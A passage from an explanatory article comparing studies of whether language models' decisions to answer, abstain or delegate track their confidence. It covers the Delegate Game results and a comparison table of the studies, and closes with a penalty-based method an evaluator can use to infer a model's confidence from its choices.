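Ackerman had to infer confidence from an earlier test with the same questions. One measure was whether the model had answered correctly, and the other was how widely it had spread its probability over the options. For three older Claude models that did not return token probabilities, Ackerman estimated the spread from repeated answers at $T = 1$, which are ordinary forced choices.

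After controlling for cues such as topic and question length, the decision to answer had a correlation of at most 0.3 with earlier correctness and up to nearly 0.5, in the best model, with the spread of probability. Newer models generally did better. However, when models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from their earlier ones, so their confidence may have changed too.

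Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this information to make the team more accurate than the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of scientific questions and 8.6 on one set of factual questions. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often. In an earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, although Grok 3's decisions still partly reflected which questions it could answer.

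The game does not test stated confidence numbers, so its results can't directly confirm or undermine an evaluator's rank correlation. They show that a model can have some usable information about its own confidence and still gain nothing from it because it delegates at the wrong point.

### Why the results can all hold

The studies measured different signals and put different questions to the models.

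| Study | How it measured confidence | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Number stated in the same reply as the decision | Answer or abstain, with a stated penalty |
| Pal and colleagues | Stated probability, token probability or repeated answers, depending on the experiment | Bet, search, or stand by an answer |
| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | Token probability, and a verbal class in a separate request | Answer or abstain |
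| Kumaran | Verbal class or number in a separate request, and token probability | Keep an answer or withhold it |
| Ackerman | Earlier correctness, token probability or repeated answers | Answer or delegate |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate two things: whether a model is more likely to answer when it is more confident, and how confident it must be before it answers. GPT-4o can be more likely to answer as its confidence rises and still abstain far too often. Most of Wang's models answered far too often. If a model answers every question, we can't tell from its decisions whether confidence affects them, even if its stated confidence ranks the questions well.

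The prompts also differed in how much they encouraged answering. Wang asked for the model's best answer, whereas the prompt that offered GPT-4o the chance to abstain included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and the line "It's better to be safe than sorry." Neither gives a neutral measure of how much confidence the model needs before it answers.

How well a model's actions match its statements may also depend on whether both occur in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes, then tested their behaviour. Within one conversation, the average correlation between what the models said and did was 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure. In separate conversations, the relationship disappeared for social pressure but partly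 remained on some other tasks. This could help explain Pal's results, but not Wang's, because Wang's models gave the number and the decision in a single reply.

The studies also used different models, and Pal tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models did better in the Delegate Game, and GPT-5.6 Terra did well on Smolin and Wilder's bets. We should not assume that current models will bet as badly as GPT-4o did, or that they will all respond sensibly to a penalty.

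An evaluator can test whether a model's choices match its stated confidence by adding a payoff to the forced choice. For the question about rivers, the prompt could say that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and replying "pass" earns nothing. The evaluator repeats the question in new conversations with $\lambda$ set to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30. If the model usually answers when the penalty is 5 but passes when it is 10, its choices imply a confidence between 0.83 and 0.91, which fits a stated confidence of 85. If it still answers when the penalty is 30, its choices imply a confidence of at least 0.97.

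The implied confidence applies to the river the model names, so the evaluator should compare it with the confidence stated for that river. Ten trials at each of five penalties take 50 requests per item. Gemma's results suggest trying more than one wording. If a model never passes at any penalty, its choices set only a lower limit on its confidence, and the evaluator should not rely on the model to decide when to abstain.
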